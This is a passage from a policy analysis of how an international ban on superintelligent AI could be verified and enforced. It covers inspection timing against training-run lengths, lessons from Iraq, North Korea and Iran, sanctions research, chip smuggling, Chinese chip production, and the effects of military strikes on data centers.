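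More intensive monitoring can make up for the shorter warning, but it costs more, and in Gan's model a country won't spend more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement. The cost reaches this limit after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If the lagging country had as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months even at the beginning, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

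Gan's figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts, since Gan assumed the payoffs and took several inputs from an AI Futures Project scenario. The result also depends on compute continuing to double. MIRI's revised agreement would let the council limit annual chip production, which would slow that doubling.

### Six days and a training run

Once a party has a suspicion, the draft treaties' procedure takes at least six days to get inspectors into the site, plus the council's time to decide. Whether that is fast enough depends on how many chips the project has. The draft on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations per second in half precision, a common number format. If training achieves 50% of that speed, the time needed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty's ceiling, on 16 chips is

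10²⁴ / (16 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.5) ≈ 1.26 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 4 years.

The table gives the same calculation for larger clusters and for a run a hundred times bigger, alongside the detection limits from Koopmanschap and Barten.

| H100-equivalents | Detection from the outside, without concealment | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Very unlikely | 4 years | 400 years |
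| 100 | Very unlikely | 234 days | 64 years |
| 1,000 | Difficult | 23 days | 6.4 years |
| 10,000 | Likely | 2.3 days | 234 days |
| 100,000 | Very likely | 5.6 hours | 23 days |

The times given earlier for the same chips are shorter because they are based on a lower-precision format, in which an H100 runs twice as fast. Using that format would halve every time in the table.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would pass the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP more than three days before inspectors could enter. A site with about 3,900 would reach it in six days, just as inspectors could enter. Inspectors who came too late could still find evidence of a violation, but the owner might already have copied the weights elsewhere.

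It may not be disastrous if inspectors arrive after a run has passed the ceiling, because the ceiling includes a margin of safety. If a dangerous model needed 10²⁶ FLOP, the same site would have to run for 234 days to train it, and a six-day wait would be less than 3% of that time. The time it takes anyone to become suspicious would matter far more. With 100,000 H100-equivalents, however, the run would take 23 days, and six days would be about a quarter of it.

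For cases like this, the treaty has an emergency exception that lets a party act without waiting for an inspection. A party would be most tempted to use it when a large cluster had just started work, which is also when it would know least about what the cluster was doing.

### What existing hardware can verify

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states could verify some AI agreements with existing hardware. These include agreements to pool resources in a joint project and, if the states accept some risk of misuse, agreements to share knowledge or chips. States could not yet verify rules about what data centers may compute, but the report expects this to become possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

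The report's proposed method would require verification devices in data centers and a separate data center that both sides had checked. Computers there could test whether a declared training run followed the rules without revealing its data to the other side. Satellites and spies could still show the broad outline of a rival's infrastructure, but they would rarely provide reliable details of its computations.

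A ban that lets companies run existing models but not train better ones is a rule about computations, so the Oxford finding suggests that states could not verify it properly today. Yet *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says its plan would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now.

Much of this disagreement is about secrecy. Harack and colleagues want a method that works even in military data centers without exposing what is in them. They assume that training can spread over many small sites and that algorithms may improve quickly. MIRI's team would put inspectors in the buildings and accept that sensitive information might leak. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that states can switch off any chips whose use they cannot verify, as the draft agreement provides. Verifying that a machine is off is much easier than verifying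 what it computes, but switching it off means giving up whatever it was useful for.

Researchers are trying to shorten the wait for verification technology. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a MIRI working paper, proposes a system that operators could quickly add to existing data centers. Alexander expects the technology for Plan A to take one or two years.

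### Inspections in Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear material about twice a year and found none missing. Meanwhile, Iraq was pursuing a bomb in places they did not inspect, including other buildings at Tuwaitha, the research complex they were visiting. One method was enriching uranium with large electromagnets, a technique the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned. Western analysts had not expected anyone to revive it. An AI project could similarly escape notice if it used a method that inspectors did not associate with dangerous AI.

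After its defeat, Iraq had to accept inspectors with the right to go almost anywhere. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots while inspectors photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment. In September, Iraqi forces held an inspection team in a Baghdad parking lot for four days for refusing to give up documents about the weapons program. The inspectors uncovered most of the nuclear program within months and oversaw the destruction of its main facilities. But Iraq admitted to producing biological weapons only in July 1995, after four years of inspections, and it disclosed much more when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected that August.

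Inspectors had these powers because Iraq had just lost a war and was under severe sanctions. In 1997, partly in response, the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which allows inspectors to visit undeclared sites and take environmental samples. It applies only in countries that accept it.

A state that has not lost a war can refuse inspection, as North Korea did in 1993. In 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. IAEA samples indicated that it had done so several times, and American satellite images showed two sites that appeared to hold the waste. The IAEA requested a special inspection of both in February 1993. North Korea called them military sites and refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The UN Security Council asked it to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal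 and froze its plutonium program under a 1994 deal with the United States, but it tested its first bomb in 2006.

Inspectors caught a false declaration by analyzing a few samples in the laboratory, and the refusal made other governments more suspicious. Those governments then had 13 years to respond, during which diplomacy delayed the program but didn't end it. A refusal by a state defecting from an AI ban would be just as revealing, but it could leave governments only weeks to respond.

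Inspectors can lose track of a program they once knew well, as they recently did in Iran. Just before the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below weapons grade. Iran suspended cooperation after the attacks, and the inspectors left in early July. They later returned to some undamaged sites, including the Bushehr power plant. By November they still had not been able to inspect the bombed enrichment plants, and they had been unable to verify the location of the enriched uranium for five months. Satellite images showed vehicles and blocked tunnel entrances but could not establish where the uranium was. Inspectors could similarly lose count of the surviving chips after an attack on a declared data center.

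### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The drafters took their challenge inspection from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997. Any member can request an inspection of any site in another member state. It goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours. The host must then let inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, but may restrict what they see to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

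No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection, although governments have publicly accused one another of violations. An accuser might have to reveal how it learned about the site, be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, or face a demand for an inspection in return. Members have usually preferred private questions, routine visits to declared sites or specially arranged missions, such as those in Syria. The right to request one may still deter some violations, but after so many years without use nobody can tell how much.

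The draft AI treaties add another obstacle by requiring the council to approve an inspection before it can start. The treaties might avoid some of the embarrassment by making inspections routine, since one more would hardly be an accusation against a party that already received ten a year.

### Military secrets and refused access

Military data centers may hold weapons designs or intelligence files next to the chips an inspector wants to see. Gan cites research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to verify an agreement can make a state less secure. In 1999, for example, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections in Iraq to listen in on Iraqi military communications.

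Inspectors can limit the exposure by checking only the chips, their power use and their connections. Employees can cover other equipment, and the device-based method in the Oxford report would let computers do the most sensitive checks. American and Soviet inspectors spent years visiting each other's missile bases under similar precautions. Checking software is harder, because the code of a permitted military system may look a lot like that of a forbidden one. A government could avoid part of the problem by keeping its secret work away from large AI clusters, but it would then have much less compute for that work.

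A legal right of entry cannot get inspectors into a state that is determined to refuse them. A treaty can only make refusal itself a violation, so that other parties can respond without first proving what is inside. This is useful against a state that depends on foreign chips or markets. Against the United States or China, the accuser would have only its own intelligence and whatever pressure it was willing to apply.

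### Smaller projects and better algorithms

MIRI's team cites a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a dangerous model. If that rate holds, a project that now needs 10,000 chips would need 1,000 in about two years, too few for satellites to detect reliably. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten expects agreements between distrustful states to become impossible once academic-grade hardware is enough to train dangerous AI, because anyone could hide a few machines. He concludes that the United States and China should achieve what they want from their agreement within a decade or two.

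Supporters of a permanent ban cannot accept that deadline, so they have to slow algorithmic progress. Both draft treaties restrict research. The draft by Yudkowsky and Soares also lets the head of the international agency lower the compute limits immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days without the council's approval. Lowering the limits quickly would bring more sites under the treaty, but would not help anyone find them.

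Readers of *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario, disagreed about how serious this threat is. One expected researchers to discover and publish an algorithm that could make AI superhuman on modest hardware, and wanted to stop them from sharing such work. Another thought about 90% of algorithmic progress depended on a lot of compute, which would put most of it out of reach of a small secret team. If so, limiting chips also slows the research that would make those limits obsolete.

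A third participant saw a problem with letting American and Chinese researchers watch one another's work. If either side discovered an extremely efficient method, both governments would learn it, and each could use it in secret. The ban would then depend on each government being too afraid of superintelligence to build it.

A defector could also divide a large training run among many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that such an operation is highly unlikely to stay secret. More sites mean more purchases, more network traffic and more accomplices. This argument is persuasive for a run that needs thousands of chips, but less so for one that needs a few dozen.

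### False alarms

Suppose that 1,000 data centers are large enough to house a banned project and one of them is hiding one. A detection method flags that site 90% of the time and wrongly flags each of the others 1% of the time. On average it would flag about ten sites wrongly, so a flagged site would have only about an 8% chance of housing the project. Inspectors could visit every flagged site within weeks, but a government that bombed one would probably hit an ordinary business.

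Under continuous monitoring, even a low error rate produces frequent false alarms. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* reports results for five-minute windows with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A day contains 288 of these windows, so at that rate a data center that complied with the ban would set off about three alarms a day. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for patterns lasting hours or days, which is feasible because a large training run lasts much longer than that.

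Governments can also misjudge a country they have studied for years. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. Their evidence included aluminum tubes that most agencies thought were for centrifuges, and the account of an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who described mobile biological laboratories. The tubes were for rockets, and Curveball later admitted he had lied.

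UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections over the next four months. On March 7, 2003, the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, reported better cooperation and asked for a few more months. The United States and its allies invaded on March 20. An American-led team of more than a thousand people then searched the country and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had no stockpiles of banned weapons.

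Inspectors had formed a more accurate picture of Iraq than national intelligence agencies had, but they could not persuade governments that had already made up their minds. Iraq's earlier deception made its denials hard to believe, and inspectors can never prove that nothing is hidden. The draft treaties would let a state judge its own evidence before taking a Protective Action, and in 2002 the US government would have said it had plenty of evidence.

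## Sanctions and cutting off chips

When a government finds a banned project, or a state refuses to let inspectors in, the government can pressure the defector without using force. Trade embargoes, asset freezes and visa bans punish the defector and may persuade it to stop. Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, by contrast, can slow a project even if the defector never changes its mind.

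| Measure | Effect on the defector | Rough time to take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Asset freezes and visa bans | Punish leaders, companies and researchers | Days to impose, often years to change a policy |
| Trade embargo | Reduces the income of the whole economy | Months to years |
| Ending cloud access | Stops work on rented chips | Hours or days |
| Ending chip exports | Stops the project from growing but leaves its present chips running | Months |
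| Ending sales, spare parts and servicing for chip factories | Lowers the defector's own chip output | Months to years |

Chipmaking machines need constant servicing from the companies that built them. In October 2022 the United States barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese chip factories without a license, and American suppliers withdrew their engineers from the Chinese memory maker YMTC.

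### Denying hardware to non-parties

Under Article VI of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-parties. They would also need authorization from the coalition's technical body to sell non-parties any other chip made with a 28-nanometer process or better. That technology dates from about 2011, so the rule covers ordinary processors, including chips in phones, laptops and many cars. A state that stayed out for reasons unrelated to superintelligence could therefore need the coalition's permission for much of its electronics trade.

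People in non-party states could still use the cloud to rent chips located in party states, and inspectors would check that nobody used them for banned training. MIRI's team says the coalition could go further and ban these rentals, or even access to AI models.

The team thinks these measures are necessary because a pause by the leaders alone would not last. It estimates that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

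A non-party can also undermine the ban without trying to build ASI. In an analysis of states that stay outside its agreement, MIRI points out that someone has to pay to monitor them, which is a heavy burden for small members. A party could move secret research to a non-party's territory, and AI researchers could emigrate there. Companies in non-party states could undercut competitors that pay for safety and monitoring, and those competitors might then lobby their own governments to stay out too. Researchers in non-party states could also keep improving algorithms.

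Under MIRI's proposal, member states would offer non-parties reasons to join, including access to the coalition's computing clusters and help with the cost of monitoring. Members could ban imports of AI services from states that stayed out and restrict their supplies of raw materials. The research ban would apply to members' citizens abroad, so a researcher who emigrated to continue banned work would risk arrest. Governments would also pay former AI developers to do safer work, which would make them more expensive for a defector to hire.

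Sanctions and cutting off chips would probably be effective against a mid-sized country that needed foreign chips and experts. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which leaves less than a fifth for everyone else. MIRI thinks that if the coalition included both countries and their close allies, an outsider would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. If China stayed out, the coalition would face a country that already makes AI chips and trains its own experts.

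### How often sanctions work

The best-known study of sanctions, from the Peterson Institute for International Economics, covers 204 episodes, mostly from the twentieth century. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues judged 34% of them at least partly successful. The success rate was about half when the goal was a modest policy change and about 30% when it was to weaken the target's military.

Those figures depend heavily on how researchers define success. *Biased Sanctions?*, by van Bergeijk and Siddiquee, argues that the institute changed how it selected and coded cases between the 1990 and 2007 editions of its database without reporting this openly, and that the changes made a finding of success more likely. The political scientist Robert Pape had earlier accepted only five of the 40 successes listed among the 1990 edition's 115 cases, which implies a success rate of about 4%. In most of the other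 35, he thought that military force had decided the outcome, that the target had never conceded, or that the case did not involve economic sanctions.

A later database also records threats that governments never had to carry out. Its first version covers 888 cases between 1971 and 2000, in which threats alone often worked. Threats and sanctions succeeded more often when an international institution took part and when the target faced severe costs. A treaty on ASI would supply the institution, but severe costs are hard to impose on a large economy.

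Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, thinks sanctions work against nuclear proliferation mainly as a threat. His paper *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) analyzes a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and a new dataset of American nonproliferation sanctions. The threat became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that penalized states seeking the bomb. Since then, Miller finds, sanctions have deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programs but have failed to stop programs already under way. States that relied on the United States for trade and security held back because they had the most to lose. Those that went ahead were isolated regimes with little to lose, and they account for most of the cases in which sanctions were imposed and their effects can be observed.

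Suppose 20 governments want a nuclear weapon. Fear of sanctions stops 15 of them, and the other five build one and endure the sanctions. A researcher who counted only imposed sanctions would find that they never worked, even though the threat of sanctions had stopped three-quarters of the governments.

Miller also studies South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on American protection. In 1976 South Korea canceled its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium after the United States threatened its reactor financing and possibly the alliance. But in the same decade more states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and suppliers began to coordinate their limits on nuclear exports, so it is hard to say how much of the decline in new programs was due to sanctions. The United States also did not always keep its sanctions in place. It cut off aid to Pakistan over uranium enrichment in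 1979, then resumed it two years later because it wanted Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

If Miller is right, the threat of sanctions should keep many smaller countries from starting an ASI project. It is less likely to restrain the United States or China, which have the most advanced AI projects and depend least on other countries. If a ban first halted those projects, both governments would again have to decide whether to start, though they would still have the chips and researchers.

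### North Korea

North Korea announced its exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but the UN Security Council did not impose sanctions over its nuclear program until October 2006, five days after its first nuclear test. MIRI's team cites the sanctions resolution as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty. It is a poor precedent for timing, because the equivalent under a ban on superintelligence would be to impose sanctions after someone had built it.

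The UN Security Council's first sanctions on North Korea covered mainly weapons, nuclear goods and luxuries. In 2016 and 2017, after more nuclear and missile tests, the Council banned most of the country's exports, including coal, iron, seafood and textiles, and limited its oil imports. South Korea's central bank estimated that North Korean exports fell by 86% in 2018 and that the economy shrank by about 4%. North Korea kept its nuclear weapons and found other income. The FBI blames North Korean hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025.

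Enforcement weakened as relations among the great powers worsened. China, which accounts for nearly all of North Korea's trade, applied the sanctions unevenly, and in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that monitored them.

Bargaining had worked better for a time. *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2019), a commentary for the think tank CNAS, notes that the 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium program for eight years. North Korea violated the spirit of the deal by starting a secret enrichment program, but only after the United States had repeatedly delayed the promised benefits, including sanctions relief.

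### Iran

Iran is the best evidence that sanctions can get a government to negotiate. The Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran in December 2006, and over the next seven years the country went from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000. The pressure increased sharply in 2012, when the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States threatened foreign banks that handled payments for it. Iran's oil exports fell by about half. In June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned on getting sanctions lifted, and his government reached an interim deal that November. The full agreement of July 2015 limited enrichment in return for sanctions relief.

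The harshest sanctions produced an interim deal in less than two years, but the final agreement came almost nine years after the first UN sanctions. Sanctions were only part of the cause, because the United States also made a concession by letting Iran keep some enrichment.

Trump left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 and restored American sanctions, although Iran was complying. Miller sees this as part of a pattern. Sanctions on Iraq stayed in place after it had dismantled its weapons programs, and Libya's Muammar Qaddafi gave up his in 2003 but was overthrown in 2011 with the help of a NATO air campaign. A government that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to stop. A review of Miller's later work for ISSF, an online forum on international security, adds that Trump's decision showed how tempting it is for a president to abandon commitments made by the other political party.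 Miller recommends involving Congress early and making sanctions relief prompt and substantial.

MIRI's revised draft agreement sets conditions for when a Protective Action must end but none for when sanctions must be lifted, so a defecting state could not be sure that giving up its chips would end the sanctions.

The Iran agreement included a useful device called snapback. If a participant complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote, but it could not veto the return of the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned at the end of September, though Russia and China refused to recognize them. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 makes it hard to judge what the restored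 sanctions would have achieved.

A ban on superintelligence could use snapback sanctions to get around the American and Chinese vetoes in MIRI's revised agreement. Sanctions would begin automatically after a state refused an inspection and would stay in place until the council agreed to lift them, so a defector's ally on the council could not block them.

### Smuggled chips

Cutting off a state's chips depends on tracking small, valuable goods that many people want to buy. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. A tenth of those, connected together, could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks.

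Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists discover about a quarter of AI chip smuggling, though the share could plausibly be as low as 10% or as high as 80%. In the largest known case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes how the suspects allegedly used false documents and dummy equipment to pass audits. Treaty inspectors would therefore have to test the chips they counted.

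Much smaller thefts would matter too. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people with illegally selling AI servers to Chinese customers, and China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that the alleged central figure was a senior manager at Nvidia. The scheme involved 130 servers. If each held the usual eight B300 chips, together they would match roughly 2,500 H100s and could reach the treaties' ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about nine days.

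Trade statistics also suggest that a lot of hardware reaches China without appearing in Malaysia's export records. Epoch found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

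American authorities have responded with prosecutions, fines and new license requirements. Fortune (2026) puts penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor smuggling to China at nearly $420 million in twelve months. That includes a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials for illegally shipping $126 million of its chipmaking equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department will require licenses for shipments of advanced chips to five more countries, with an exception for some companies headquartered in the United States.

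A treaty that included China should reduce the trade in smuggled chips, because reselling them is legal there today and would become a crime. It would do less to stop a government from buying smuggled chips itself.

### China's own chips

China is the only country under strict chip controls that can make AI chips in large numbers. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer, to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power.

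The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the market, and Huawei has been using up a stockpile of foreign memory. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China produced for it in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

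Enforcers of a ban have to worry about absolute numbers rather than those percentages, which would matter a great deal in a commercial race. For a banned project, 880,000 H100-equivalents is an enormous amount of hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* notes that a lab with a million could run dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once.

Huawei's chips are harder to use than their raw numbers suggest because its software is less mature, and it is unclear how well they can train the largest models. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the Chinese company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If the claim is right, export controls can slow a Chinese project but can no longer prevent one.

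### Chips and models already in place

Export controls do nothing about the chips a defector already has. Those chips could still be enough under a ban, because the defector's competitors would have stopped training larger models. MIRI expects non-parties' hardware to wear out and become obsolete. The rest of the world would pull ahead if it kept building, as Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. As for wear, if a tenth of a 100,000-chip cluster failed each year, about 59,000 chips would still work after five years.

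MIRI's team mentions locks built into new chips as a possible remedy. Several parties would have to keep renewing each chip's license, and if a state withdrew, the others could let the licenses on its chips lapse. This would extend their control from future sales to chips already installed, but only those built with the locks, so a state that knew it might defect would prefer to keep its older chips.

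Rented chips are easier to cut off. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies own more than 70% of the world's AI compute, so the US government could end most foreign access with a few orders. Governments would first have to identify the customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be using anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents remotely. The range is wide because cloud providers don't publish the figure.

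Model weights are even harder to withhold. In late 2026, the best models with publicly available weights, most of them Chinese, are only some months behind the best closed ones. A sanctioned state can download one, which saves it the cost of training the model and gives it an assistant for writing code and designing experiments. It would still need chips to run many copies or to train the model much further. A ban could only stop companies from publishing more capable weights.

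### Slow sanctions and fast training

Even the harshest sanctions on Iran took more than a year to produce a deal, whereas a large training run may take only weeks. If governments began discussing sanctions only after discovering the run, they would be too late.

Supporters of sanctions can reply that the training run is the last step of a longer project. A defector first has to gather chips, build a data center and keep inspectors away, and each step could trigger a penalty. Governments can also act fast when they agree. Within days of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western countries froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. The war continued, so a quick penalty does not guarantee that policy will change quickly. For a ban on ASI, the penalty would have to be predictable enough to influence a government before it decided whether to defect, as in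 Miller's account of nuclear weapons.

### Retaliation and divided coalitions

A large economy can retaliate against economic pressure, as China did in 2025, when its threat to trade helped loosen American controls on technology. That April, China answered American tariffs by requiring licenses to export several rare earths, metals used in electric motor magnets, and within two months some carmakers had to pause production. In October it announced wider controls. After Trump met Xi Jinping, China suspended the wider controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

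Sanctions also put pressure on the countries that impose them. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as the United States. But China's government controls the press and faces no elections, so it may be willing to endure more.

Sanctions also cost the countries that impose them, so coalitions tend to weaken over time. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated export controls against the Communist bloc through a committee called CoCom. But in the early 1980s, a Toshiba subsidiary and the Norwegian company Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could make quieter submarine propellers. In December 2025, the US government relaxed its own controls on AI chips by deciding to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more capable successor to the H100.

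Chip controls need fewer participants than an oil embargo because only a few companies can make the essential parts. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could together withhold most of those parts. But because production is so concentrated, the controls would depend on every one of these countries. The Dutch government alone, for example, could reopen the supply of the most advanced lithography machines.

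### A defector that will pay the price

A government that expects superintelligence to bring it decisive power may regard sanctions as temporary, since no one could enforce them if it succeeded. The threat of losing trade would then do little to deter it, and even less to deter a state like North Korea, which has already lost most of its trade.

Denying a defector chips can still help by giving other countries more time to stop its project. Suppose they have a 10% chance of doing so each month, another invented figure. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 23 days on 100,000 H100-equivalents, which gives them about an 8% chance of stopping it. If export controls have limited the defector to 10,000, the run takes 234 days and the chance rises to about 56%. In the earlier arithmetic, a state that saw a 2% risk of losing control held back once the chance of being stopped reached 61%, which in this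 example would take about nine months.

The calculation holds only if the controls had already kept the defector from acquiring the other 90,000 chips. A coalition that kept selling chips until it had evidence of a banned run would gain almost no time.

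## What military strikes on data centers could achieve

If sanctions fail or would take too long, other states can try to destroy the defector's hardware. Nobody has yet bombed a data center to stop an AI project. The best evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programs and from the commercial data centers that Iranian drones hit in March 2026.

### Targets

A large data center is hard to protect because it fills an ordinary building and much of its power and cooling equipment stands outdoors. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that nobody can currently defend an above-ground site against hypersonic missiles. The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website counts networking, power and cooling equipment as AI hardware along with the chips, so a Protective Action could target any of them.

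| Target | Immediate effect | Rough time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers and power lines | Chips switch off, mostly undamaged | Weeks with spares or generators, otherwise up to years |
| Cooling towers and chillers | Chips shut down before they overheat | Weeks to months |
| Outside network cables | Users lose access, but training can continue | Hours to days |
| The chips themselves | The project loses its scarcest input | Months to years, depending on supply |
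| Chip factories | Nothing at first, then fewer replacements | Months to years |

Cutting off a data center's power is the easiest way to stop a project quickly, but the owner may be able to reconnect the chips or move them to another building. Destroying the chips takes more explosives. Servers usually hold eight chips each, so 100,000 H100s fill about 12,500 servers. A few missiles would miss most of these servers, though fire, smoke and water could ruin many that were not hit.

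Cutting the network cables that lead out of a data center would hardly slow a training run, because the chips exchange data inside the building. It could still be a useful first step, since the owner would find it harder to send the model elsewhere during the attack.

Chip factories are delicate. In March 2021, a fire damaged about two dozen machines at a Renesas chip factory in Japan, and output took about three months to recover even though suppliers rushed to help. A bombed factory under an embargo would not get that help. Bombing it would also cut off chips for cars, phones and hospitals.

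### What would survive

The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes and fit on a pocket-sized drive. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could send them abroad in 27 minutes. The saved copies that let developers resume training are several times larger, but one would still fit on a handful of drives.

The training code and the researchers' methods are even easier to copy. Researchers would also survive if attackers hit only hardware and facilities, as the draft treaties envisage.

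Israel targeted nuclear scientists in its June 2025 strikes on Iran, killing at least 14 leading ones, according to an Israeli ambassador cited in CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program*. David Albright, a former UN nuclear inspector, thinks such killings have made it less certain that Iran could build a working bomb. He argues that bombs can destroy know-how, the practical skill of making a design work, even though they cannot destroy knowledge. The same may be true of AI, where running a very large cluster takes experience that few people have. But more of that experience is now in the AI systems that write the labs' code, and a government can copy those too.

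### Stopping a run and keeping it stopped

Suppose a strike hits a site with 100,000 H100s halfway through a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The table shows how much longer the run would take on the surviving chips once they were working again.

| Chips that survive | Time to finish from a saved copy | Time to start over |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (only power lost) | 12 days | 23 days |
| 10,000 | 117 days | 234 days |
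| 1,000 | 3.2 years | 6.4 years |

A project that lost 90% of its chips could still finish within four months of restarting. Attackers would have to destroy about 99% of the chips to delay it by years, and better algorithms could shorten even that delay. If training became three times as efficient each year, the rate MIRI's team cites, a project left with 1,000 chips could finish in about 16 months by adopting each improvement as it came.

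The owner would also try to replace the lost chips. Preparing a building for them may not take long. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI, by its own account, took 122 days to turn an empty factory in Memphis into a data center with 100,000 Nvidia chips. Under an embargo, the supply of chips would limit how fast the owner could rebuild.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how long rebuilding would take under an embargo, but Epoch AI's figures on chip production and smuggling allow a rough one. If China's government took all of Huawei's expected 2026 output, it could replace 100,000 H100-equivalents in about six weeks, or about five months if the chips used only Chinese memory. A country without chip factories would have to smuggle. Chinese buyers smuggled in roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents a year, so a smaller state that managed a tenth as much would need five years. Making its own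 chips would take longer. TSMC needed nearly four years to bring its first Arizona factory into volume production, even with every supplier cooperating.

A strike combined with an embargo could stop a mid-sized country for years. It would delay China by months at most unless the attackers also destroyed chip factories, which would mean a much larger war.

### Data centers hit in recent wars

According to Microsoft, Russia aimed cruise missiles at a Ukrainian government data center early in its 2022 invasion. Ukraine had changed its law a week earlier so that agencies could move their data to commercial clouds, and much of it was soon on servers abroad.

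The clearest case so far came in the Gulf on March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage and disrupted power (Fortune, 2026). The newsletter article *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* says this may be the first time data centers were targeted in wartime, though the Ukrainian case suggests otherwise.

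Amazon's repair estimates kept growing. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reports that the company first forecast several hours, then at least a day. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that by March 3 it expected a "prolonged" recovery. On April 30, two months after the attack, the damaged regions still could not support customers' applications. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) estimated that full recovery would take nearly six months.

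Cloud companies divide each region into separate data centers that back one another up. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that drones disabled two of the UAE region's three data centers at once, so the usual backup plans failed.

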